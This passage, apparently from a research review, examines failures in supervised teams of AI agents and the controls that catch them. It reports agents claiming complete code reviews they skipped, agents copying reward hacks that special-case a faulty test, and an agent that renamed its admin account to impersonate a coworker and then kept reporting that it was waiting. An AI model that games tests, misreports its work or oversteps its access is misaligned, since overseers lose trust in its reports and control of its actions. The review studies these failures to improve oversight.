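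Workers' reports about their own checking can be especially misleading. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs (54% of all runs), the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A supervisor that sees only the agent's report cannot tell these runs from ones where the review was complete.

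Evidence can also go missing between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. A verifier that receives a well-formed message with only three of four required items may approve it.

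Hierarchical teams completed only 3.2% of tasks under these faults, while flat teams completed 53.0%. Almost all the difference came from faults in the last handoff, which carries the evidence to the agent that verifies the work or makes the decision. In the flat design, that agent could often get the evidence by another route. The researchers chose how often and where to introduce faults, so these results do not predict how often hierarchies fail in ordinary use. But they do show the danger of giving a supervisor only one source of evidence.

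### Checks that start from the same inputs

A supervisor can read everything its worker read and still repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 runs. The approved errors had five different origins, and each calls for a different kind of evidence:

| Origin of the error | Runs | What a checker needs to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The facts behind the decision, checked afresh |
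| Fabrication | 16 | The source of the claim |
| Garbled handoff | 6 | The user's original request |
| Misread or dropped observation | 4 | The original page or tool result |
| Defective task description | 2 | The user's answer to a clarifying question |

In some of these runs, the verifier reached the same wrong decision as the worker from the same inputs. In others, it correctly confirmed the solution to a different task from the one the user had set. More reasoning by the verifier would not have helped in those cases, because it was not checking the work against the user's request.

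A supervisor that uses a different model can still miss an error if it relies on the same source as the agent it checks. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's 2026 study of models that approve payments, in which everything that reliably fooled the monitors came through a source of evidence the monitors shared. If the retailer's order database has the wrong delivery date, the supervisor needs another source, such as the delivery company's records, to find the mistake.

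A supervisor sometimes has hardly any separate work to check because it does most of the reasoning itself instead of dividing the task into steps that can be carried out and verified. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "pseudo-orchestration" and describes it as a problem that developers run into when they build teams on current agent software. The system looks like a team but has little more protection against the supervisor's errors than a single agent.

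### The "CEO" of Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervisor that shared its worker's weaknesses in a real business. In the first phase, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a supervisor called Seymour Cash as the shop's CEO. Seymour Cash set sales targets, received Claudius's reports and approved or denied its financial requests.

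The supervisor, Cash, was less strict than the fall in discounts alone would suggest. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of such requests. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount would have given up only part.

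The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the CEO. The drop in discounts may have had several causes, because Claudius also received newer models, better instructions and new tools during the same period, and employees grew tired of haggling. Anthropic gives more credit to making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

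Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed setting a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January, both agents were enthusiastic. Cash researched suppliers and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent knew or considered that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Cash canceled the deal after another employee pointed this out. The second approval had added no protection because neither agent had consulted anything that could have revealed the problem.

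Cash was supposed to keep Claudius disciplined, but the two agents also sometimes chatted all night, drifting from business into messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompts eventually stopped these chats.

### Noticing an error without removing it

In 29 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. In 14 others, an agent only expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and there was no follow-up. Thirty-four runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

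The zero is partly a result of what the researchers counted. They traced the earliest error that contributed to each failure, and an error that an agent had fully repaired would not usually qualify. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin later than the human label, the agents made a real error at the labeled step and repaired it, but the run later failed because of a different error. Agents can therefore repair errors, but the study does not show how often they do. It is more useful for explaining why some repairs failed.

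Magentic-One's supervisor is the clearest case. When its ledger showed that the team was repeating itself, the supervisor wrote a new plan. But the plan usually changed only the next action and kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. The same thing would happen if the retailer's supervisor assumed that a customer's order was in the European database when it was in the American one. The worker would search by order number and find nothing. The supervisor would detect the lack of progress and suggest searching by name, then by email address, but the worker would still be searching the wrong database.

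Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, only about 11% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps, and more than half of those contain an error. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 64% avoid failure, and nine in ten of those are free of errors. The model shows why detection has no value by itself. A team whose ledger flags every loop is no better off than one without repair if its new plans never remove the error.

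### No rule or power to stop

Some runs continue because nothing in the design ends them. Wang and colleagues describe one from a simulated software company, separate from their 95 runs. An agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still renamed.

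This agent had no supervisor, but one that only waits for its workers to finish would not have helped. A rule that ended the run after, say, five turns without progress would have prevented most of the wasted effort. The rule would not have restored the account's name, so whoever received the escalation would also have needed a record of what the agent had changed.

A supervisor may object to an action and still be unable to prevent it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. An advisory review can record a rejection while the action remains possible, whereas an effective gate connects the decision to the software that carries out the action. If the retailer's supervisor writes "do not pay" in a log that the payment system never reads, the customer still gets the money. A supervisor that can block actions also needs a standard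 for when to do so, as Seymour Cash's approvals show.

The software around a supervisor also needs a stop rule. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in one collection used by Wang and colleagues, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the supervisor and ended its work. In 25 of these runs, the test software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced, when it should have reported a failed run. The collection's labelers blamed an agent other than the supervisor in 21 of those 25 runs. This finding comes from a text search of the logs, so it does not depend on Claude's annotations. It also complicates the comparison with CaptainAgent, because 55% of the Magentic-One failures in the main sample ended this way.

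### Which controls could have reached the errors?

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. Several controls could qualify for the same run, but only one could be the most direct:

| Control | What it does | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the worker did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
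| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Recheck against the environment | Looks again at the page, file or database behind a belief | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall or stop rule | Acts when a run makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Source records | Reject a claim that has no source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Lets a person veto the work or take over | 33% | 0 runs |
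| Action rules | Check each action before it takes effect | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Compare the result with a known requirement | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination rules | Control handoffs and who owns what | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separation of data and commands | Keeps text the agent reads from directing its actions | 4% | 1 run |
| Checkpoint | Restores an earlier saved state | 1% | 0 runs |

An independent judge ranks first because many logs contained evidence that nobody had used. Source records could have helped with fewer errors, but they were most often the direct remedy, mainly for fabrications. A worker that must attach a search result to every claim can't easily report a search it never made.

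The figure for checkpoints is only 1%, even though Wang and colleagues also found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs (37%). This is probably because a checkpoint can't detect errors, so another control has to notice the error and work out when it was introduced. Even the best method tested on one of the collections identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. In 56 other runs, a perfectly timed restoration would still have failed, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stop rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

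Restoring a saved state would probably work less well in a business. In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so there was little to undo beyond the agents' own beliefs and files. Restoring a refund agent to an earlier state, for example, would not bring back money it had already sent.

The percentages are judgments about what each control could have reached, not success rates, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the tasks with the controls in place. A judge that reads the right evidence may still ignore it, as agents did in 19 of the runs. Removing one error would not always have prevented the failure either, because a second, independent fault contributed in 34 of the runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run for a similar reason.

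Both collections of logs date from 2025, and newer models may make better use of the available evidence. The larger limitation is that the study includes no successful runs, so it can't show how much correct work each control would have rejected. By the supervisor formula, a judge that could catch 74% of these errors would still lower a team's success rate if it spoiled correct work more often than it repaired faulty work.

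## How do bad practices spread among workers, and does oversight stop them?

Most of the errors in the previous section were wrong beliefs or decisions that entered a run and stayed there. Workers can also copy bad practices from one another, or each can leave a duty to someone else. In recent experiments, rejecting bad work often did not stop other workers from copying it, and reviewing each piece separately did not reliably get anyone to check the whole.

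The refund task shows how these problems differ. If a supervisor has given its workers the wrong return period, as in the earlier example, it can fix this by sending a corrected instruction. Now suppose one worker discovers that the payment system accepts any text in the identity-check field. It types "verified" without checking, and the others see its approved refunds and do the same. They may all know the rule, so the supervisor has no false fact to correct. Finally, suppose nobody is assigned to check whether two workers are refunding the same order. Each worker may leave the check to the others, and a supervisor that searches the logs for false statements will find none.

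### Copied cheating

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy it. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

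Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent could either submit a correct program and fail that one test, or report the test as faulty. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that one input. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models confirmed them without knowing which condition each agent was in.

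In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Most of these experiments had no supervisor. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves may explain part of this difference, since one that tempts an agent to cheat may tempt its teammates too. But the effect was also large when Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

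| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and didn't read it.

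Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with earlier models and different cheats. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. A company therefore can't assume that a model resistant to one kind of cheat will resist others.

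Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents with no supervisor and no labels. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, and one agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

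### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

A supervisor would normally reject a cheat, and one of Vaid's experiments tested whether this stops cheating from spreading. It replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that could read each submission and accept or reject it. Rejected code stayed in the record, where other workers could see it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

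Some of the workers might have cheated even with nothing to copy. In the experiments that gave them nothing to copy, the cheating rate was about 6% without the sentence about acceptance and 44% with it. If the reviewer had caught the new cheats as reliably as the first ones, it could have kept most of them out of the final product. But a third of the workers would still have produced unusable code instead of reporting the faulty test.

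Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, agents copied it far more often if the record said it was accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The second explanation is that a cheat shows agents a method that works, whereas honest code always fails the faulty test. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

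Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. A supervisor that approves work first and audits it later may therefore catch cheats too late to prevent copying.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively, so most of the effect seems to depend on the conversation history.

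All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model. Ordinary work usually offers an honest way to succeed, so these rates don't predict how often workers cheat in deployed teams.

A supervisor can also encourage cheating by giving more work to the agents that do it. Hu and colleagues trained small models that learned to cheat on coding tests, then had orchestrators choose one of four coders for each task. The orchestrators could see each coder's earlier code, test results, size and cost. Several chose the cheating coder more often than a version of the same model that had not learned to cheat. They relied on a pass record that cheating had inflated, though they did not cheat themselves.

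Hu and colleagues also tested verifiers that could block a submission. The verifiers stopped most cheats, but most of them let more through when they could see that the code had passed the tests. Even the verifiers that let almost no cheats through rejected some correct programs, an error which *g* represents in the supervisor formula.

### A duty that each agent leaves to the others

Diffusion of responsibility means that people are less likely to act on a problem when others could also act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models. Its two software tasks used a supervisor-worker system in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The manager could read the shared files and run programs, so it could have tested the finished product, but it could not edit the code. In the basic design, it also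 could not message the coders after handing out the work.

The first task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, while the $1,000 budget covered treatment for only 14 patients. The agents therefore could not meet both requirements and had to choose between them.

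With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. On the second task, a news recommender in which the most popular articles were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model can therefore have a small gap on one task and a much larger gap on another.

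To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients and whether any had tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents that noticed harm ignored it, explained it away or said somebody else should fix it. The team of nine Mythos Preview agents tested the program less often than the single Mythos Preview agent, noticed harm less often and was less likely to attempt a fix, even though any of the nine could have done so.

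Across all five models, the single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' did. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 3.9 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but it isn't proof, because the researchers observed these behaviors and did not assign them. The model that labeled the transcripts also had each program's final result, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so something else must account for most of it.

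Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams. A safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to edit any file. A safety document was a specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work. The table shows the change in safety score compared with the basic team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
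|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining the lead and the document worked most reliably. The lead mainly increased testing and fixing, while the document barely changed either. The researchers think the document instead made the agents' individual decisions more cautious. Because the goals conflicted, a higher safety score also meant higher costs or fewer article views.

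Group chat had uneven effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by about three with Opus 4.6. A chat lets agents report a problem but doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for it. Having agents critique each other's work was no more reliable, whether the reviewers were other coders, dedicated agents or the manager, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making the manager responsible for concerns that coders reported didn't reliably help either, probably because coders who never run the complete program have little to report.

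*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same kinds of task, reports that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, a coder wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having developed a more balanced one itself.

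Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams on ten consulting assignments, ranging from waste management to evading sanctions. Some teams had a partner who delegated through four managers, while others had no hierarchy. A language model graded the proposals on a seven-point scale, using ethical principles from Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to guide its models' behavior. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly below a single agent, and the gap was smaller for most newer models. Hierarchy did not close the gap. When the prompts put business first, Opus 4.7 teams with a hierarchy scored 0.95 points below a single agent, and those without one scored 0.81 points below.

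With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's. The lead's authority may matter, since Shen and colleagues found in the earlier study that when ordinary team members emailed ethical concerns, other agents ignored the emails and then stopped including the senders.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that share a resource but work for different people. It compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The coordinator produced better group outcomes in all four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic calendar, and group orders and bookings. On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator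 but 30% as a team whose agents could message one another.

In larger teams, often no agent made a decision. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but the main comparison does not test supervision, because the coordinator had no workers and the separate agents had no supervisor or common goal. The closest match in the refund task would be four workers sharing a $5,000 daily limit, each trying to pay its own customers first.

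Paliskara and colleagues came closer to a supervised team when they added a lead to three of the settings:

| Setting | What the lead could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Direct the others, and in some versions be the only agent able to change jobs | 13 to 57 points closer to the best outcome |
| Software queue, hardest scenario | Direct the others, who still merged their own changes | Fell from 65% to 38% of the best outcome with Opus 5, and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5 |
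| Group orders and bookings | Be the only agent able to complete the purchase | No clear change |

In the computing budget scenario, the lead could see all the jobs on a shared dashboard and was instructed to put the budget where it would do the most good. The lead in the software queue had no such guidance. When the researchers gave the lead and the other agents a priority order, and the lead immediately dropped the least important change, the teams reached 95% and 96% of the best outcome, though each scenario was run only five times. A lead was not always necessary, since Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without one.

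In the group orders, a lead could control the purchase without knowing what everyone wanted. Agents often completed an order before a message with another user's request had reached them. When failed Opus 5 orders were rerun with a lead in control, the agents honored the request in 47% of cases, about the same as when the orders were rerun unchanged (46%). When software instead blocked the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages, they honored it in 73%.

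## Which changes to a supervisor's design reduce failures?

Researchers have reduced failures by giving agents evidence to check, keeping one agent's crash from stopping the others, and telling an agent which check it failed. Adding a supervisor to a group discussion, assigning roles and enlarging the team reduced them much less. Most of these experiments used small models on narrow tasks, so a company's gains could be quite different.

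### Changing one thing at a time

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has the widest set of comparisons. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates between agents on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, coding and general knowledge. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own, for at most five rounds. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, and the researchers analyzed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

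To measure the effect of a design choice, they compared teams that differed in only that choice and answered the same questions:

| Change | Effect on failures | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agents look up source text (retrieval) | Fell from 74.6% to 36.4% | Fewer premature agreements |
| Adding a supervisor (hierarchy) | No significant change | Less switching back and forth between answers |
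| Going from three agents to seven | No significant change | Fewer reasoning errors, but more correct minority answers overruled |
| Giving agents explicit roles | No detectable effect | None detected |

The retrieval result comes from two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and the teams without retrieval had to answer from memory. The study did not test a single agent, which might have gained as much from the same access to sources.

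The supervisor in these debates could question the agents, guide them and make the final decision. On general-knowledge questions, teams of three scored 68% with a supervisor and 67% without one, while teams of five scored 68% and 62%. On medical questions, teams of three scored 58% with a supervisor and 65% without one, while teams of five scored 58% and 63%. Each configuration answered only about 100 questions, so the study could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

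Larger teams more often overruled a correct answer that only a minority held. This happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

Roles seem to help when they also give agents something else, such as evidence or permission to edit files. On one of the two retrieval question sets, teams of three with roles scored 71% and teams that had only the question scored 39%, but the roles probably came with access to evidence. On financial questions, where both groups had the same tools, teams with roles scored 44% to 49% and teams without them scored 47% to 51%. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the safety lead improved results on one task, but it also had permission to edit every file.

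### Successful debates contain errors too

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table shows how common each kind of problem was:

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tool or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
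| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Failed and successful debates contained about as many reasoning and evidence errors, and differed mainly in whether they recovered. This supports designing a supervisor to repair errors as well as prevent them. But part of the difference in recovery follows from the definitions, since some kinds of failed recovery require a wrong final answer. The language model that labeled the debates also had access to the outcome for failed debates but not for successful ones.

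Most of the agents were small open models exchanging opinions. They had no files to edit or payments to make, so the study is weaker evidence about a supervisor whose workers use tools.

### Isolating failures and retrying

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, tested a system of 11 agents that answers questions about Bangladesh's labor law. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer, a third states the governing rule, and others search the law and check the claims. The supervisor is an ordinary program with fixed rules. The researchers added its functions one at a time and ran each version on the same 500 questions:

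| Design | Failed runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence, and one failure stops the run | 71 (14.2%) | 31.2 seconds |
| Supervisor that isolates a failed agent | 24 (4.8%) | 28.1 seconds |
| Supervisor that also retries | 6 (1.2%) | 25.8 seconds |
| Full supervisor | 5 (1.0%) | 24.3 seconds |

With isolation, if the employer's advocate crashes, the supervisor records the failure and lets the other agents continue. It can then retry only that advocate. Isolation and retries produced nearly all of the improvement, since the full supervisor prevented only one more failure. The system also became faster, which Faria and colleagues attribute to no longer wasting work on runs that later crash. Running the two advocates in parallel probably also helped.

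A run counts as a success here if the system releases an opinion with at least one accepted claim. That opinion may still omit one side's argument or be legally wrong, so the table measures protection against crashes more than accuracy.

Retrying is safe in this system because answering a question twice does no harm. But a worker that issues refunds might send the money and crash before recording the payment, and a retry would then pay the customer twice. Jarmak describes a design that prevents this by having the worker save an identifier for the operation before acting. The replacement worker reuses the identifier, so the payment system can recognize the repeat and return the earlier result.

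### Checking against raw evidence

LabourCrew also restricts what its advocates can cite. They have no search tool and can cite only passages that the retrieval agents have placed in a shared record. This cut unsupported claims to 1.2%, from 6.4% in a version where the advocates could search the law themselves and cite whatever they found.

Before releasing an opinion, the system runs two checks. A program confirms that each cited passage exists and is quoted accurately, and an auditing agent looks for missing evidence and contradictions. Without either check, 8.9% of claims were unsupported. The program alone lowered this to 7.5%, the auditor alone to 4.8%, and the two together to 1.2%. The program may have helped so little on its own because an accurate quotation can still fail to support the claim.

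Faria and colleagues also compared two ways of deciding which claims to accept. When a language model decided directly, the false-accept rate was 14.7%. In the alternative, the system gives each claim a score based on its citations, its retrieval history and the advocate's confidence, and accepts claims above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using n claims that a legal reviewer had already labeled. They chose the lowest one that satisfied

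n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the false-accept rate on the labeled claims and α is the highest acceptable rate. With 99 labeled claims and α = 0.10, for example, the threshold may wrongly accept no more than nine of them. The measured false-accept rate fell to 8.1%, below the 10% target. The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the labeled ones. The system rejected about 12% of claims overall, and some of those may have been sound.

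Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested simpler checks on single agents running small models. One program recalculated the agent's stated total from the raw tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together, the two programs caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behavior caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs (17%). On 120 new runs, the two programs caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The two tests included only 127 correct runs, so the programs' true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%.

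These checks suit tasks whose answers a program can recalculate. They would miss a plausible but wrong figure in the tool result itself, such as an incorrect price in the order database.

Feedback from the environment can also reveal an agent's mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by single agents. On software tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed errors they had missed. On computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The tasks differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

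### What to tell an agent that has made an error

Dubey also tested repairs. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last information-gathering step and ran it again from there. The versions differed in what the agent learned about the failure:

| What the agent received | Wrong runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% | 14.7 |
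| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to recheck | 36% | 5.8 |
| The finding, with the figures | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check worked best, and only its advantage over a fresh attempt remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent the figures did no better, even though they included the correct total in 26 of 55 cases. The differences among the better versions may be due to chance.

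Overall, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. Detection and repair together fixed about 44% of the wrong runs (cr ≈ 0.44 in the supervisor formula) and broke no correct ones (g = 0). If those rates applied to the earlier example of four workers, success would rise from 65.6% to about 79%.

A supervisor can help agents recover from some errors by telling them more exactly where the error is. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared computer-use agents that knew only that an error existed with agents that also knew its location. Knowing the location led to 23 more recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors. Agents recovered from no planning errors on their own, because a flawed plan doesn't make anything on the screen look wrong. Even with the location, agents recovered from only two of 86 errors in deciding when to stop.

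In *Agent System Operations* (2026), a tool found the exact faulty step in all 72 runs that had one. Adding it to a system that already monitored the agent and repaired errors rescued only two more runs, which could easily be chance, and saved 1.24 steps. The remaining failures came from irreversible actions that the agent took before the next check.

### Language models as error finders

A supervisor usually has to find the error itself. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to read complete runs, decide whether each had gone wrong and identify the first mistake. The table shows results for three of the models on 600 software runs, about half of which had failed. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

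| Model | Failed runs caught | Correct runs flagged | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% |

A supervisor that stopped every run GPT-5.5 flagged would stop more than half of the correct runs. But GPT-5.5 located the first mistake to within three steps in 49% of failed runs, which may be close enough to choose a restart point.

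The researchers then trained Scout, a small model, to judge each step of a run, and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On software issues, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Opus and 76.8% for one by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scout had trained on similar tasks in both fields. On biology tasks, which were new to it, the gain was 3.1 percentage points.

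This method requires about five complete attempts per task on Terminal-Bench and three on the software issues, plus Scout's reading. It suits work in a sandbox, where the system can discard rejected attempts. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also stop an error during a run, but they did not test this.

### Letting the supervisor step in

Supervisors currently repair few errors. *MASIF* (2026) traced what happened after about 3,000 errors in multi-agent runs. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases, a manager or planner redirected the work in 9.8%, and another worker made up for the error in 1.4%.

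*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested supervisors that could intervene while a worker was running. It used replays to estimate how much damage each intervention prevented, and penalized the supervisor for the disruption it caused. Supervisors intervened in 21 of the 149 runs (14%) that would have succeeded anyway. At that rate, if one run in ten would fail without intervention, more than half of all interventions would be unnecessary even if the supervisor caught every failure.

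Other systems step in automatically. *ResonAct* (2026) monitors multi-agent systems and retries failed work. In two sets of results, it recovered 38% and 47% of the failures it detected, but made runs up to 14% longer. In Dubey's tests, a loop-stopping rule ended all five looping runs after ten steps instead of 30. This saved time, but the tasks remained unfinished because a retry would have called the same broken tool.

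Earlier warnings would leave more time to act. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict premature agreement one round ahead, using only changes in the agents' answers and confidence. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. A language model reading the same debates caught 46% of cases, and 46% of its warnings were right. That is hardly better than chance, because 44% of the debates had the problem. The researchers did not test whether acting on a warning improves the answer.

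The information a supervisor sees can help or hurt its judgment. Yang and Shi's supervisor did better when it saw the worker's tool definitions, but most of Hu and colleagues' verifiers became more lenient toward cheats when they saw that code had passed its tests. A supervisor may therefore judge better if it inspects the work before it sees the worker's test results.

### Mixing models

Using different models for the supervisor and the workers should reduce shared mistakes, but the measured benefits are small. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams did worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. In the debates, single-model teams had more trouble recovering from errors, while mixed teams had more trouble communicating. Pitre and colleagues caution that this comparison is not fair because the two groups answered different questions.

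Combining different kinds of check looks more promising. In Dubey's tests, a language model caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted results in the same set of runs.

### A test for a supervisor

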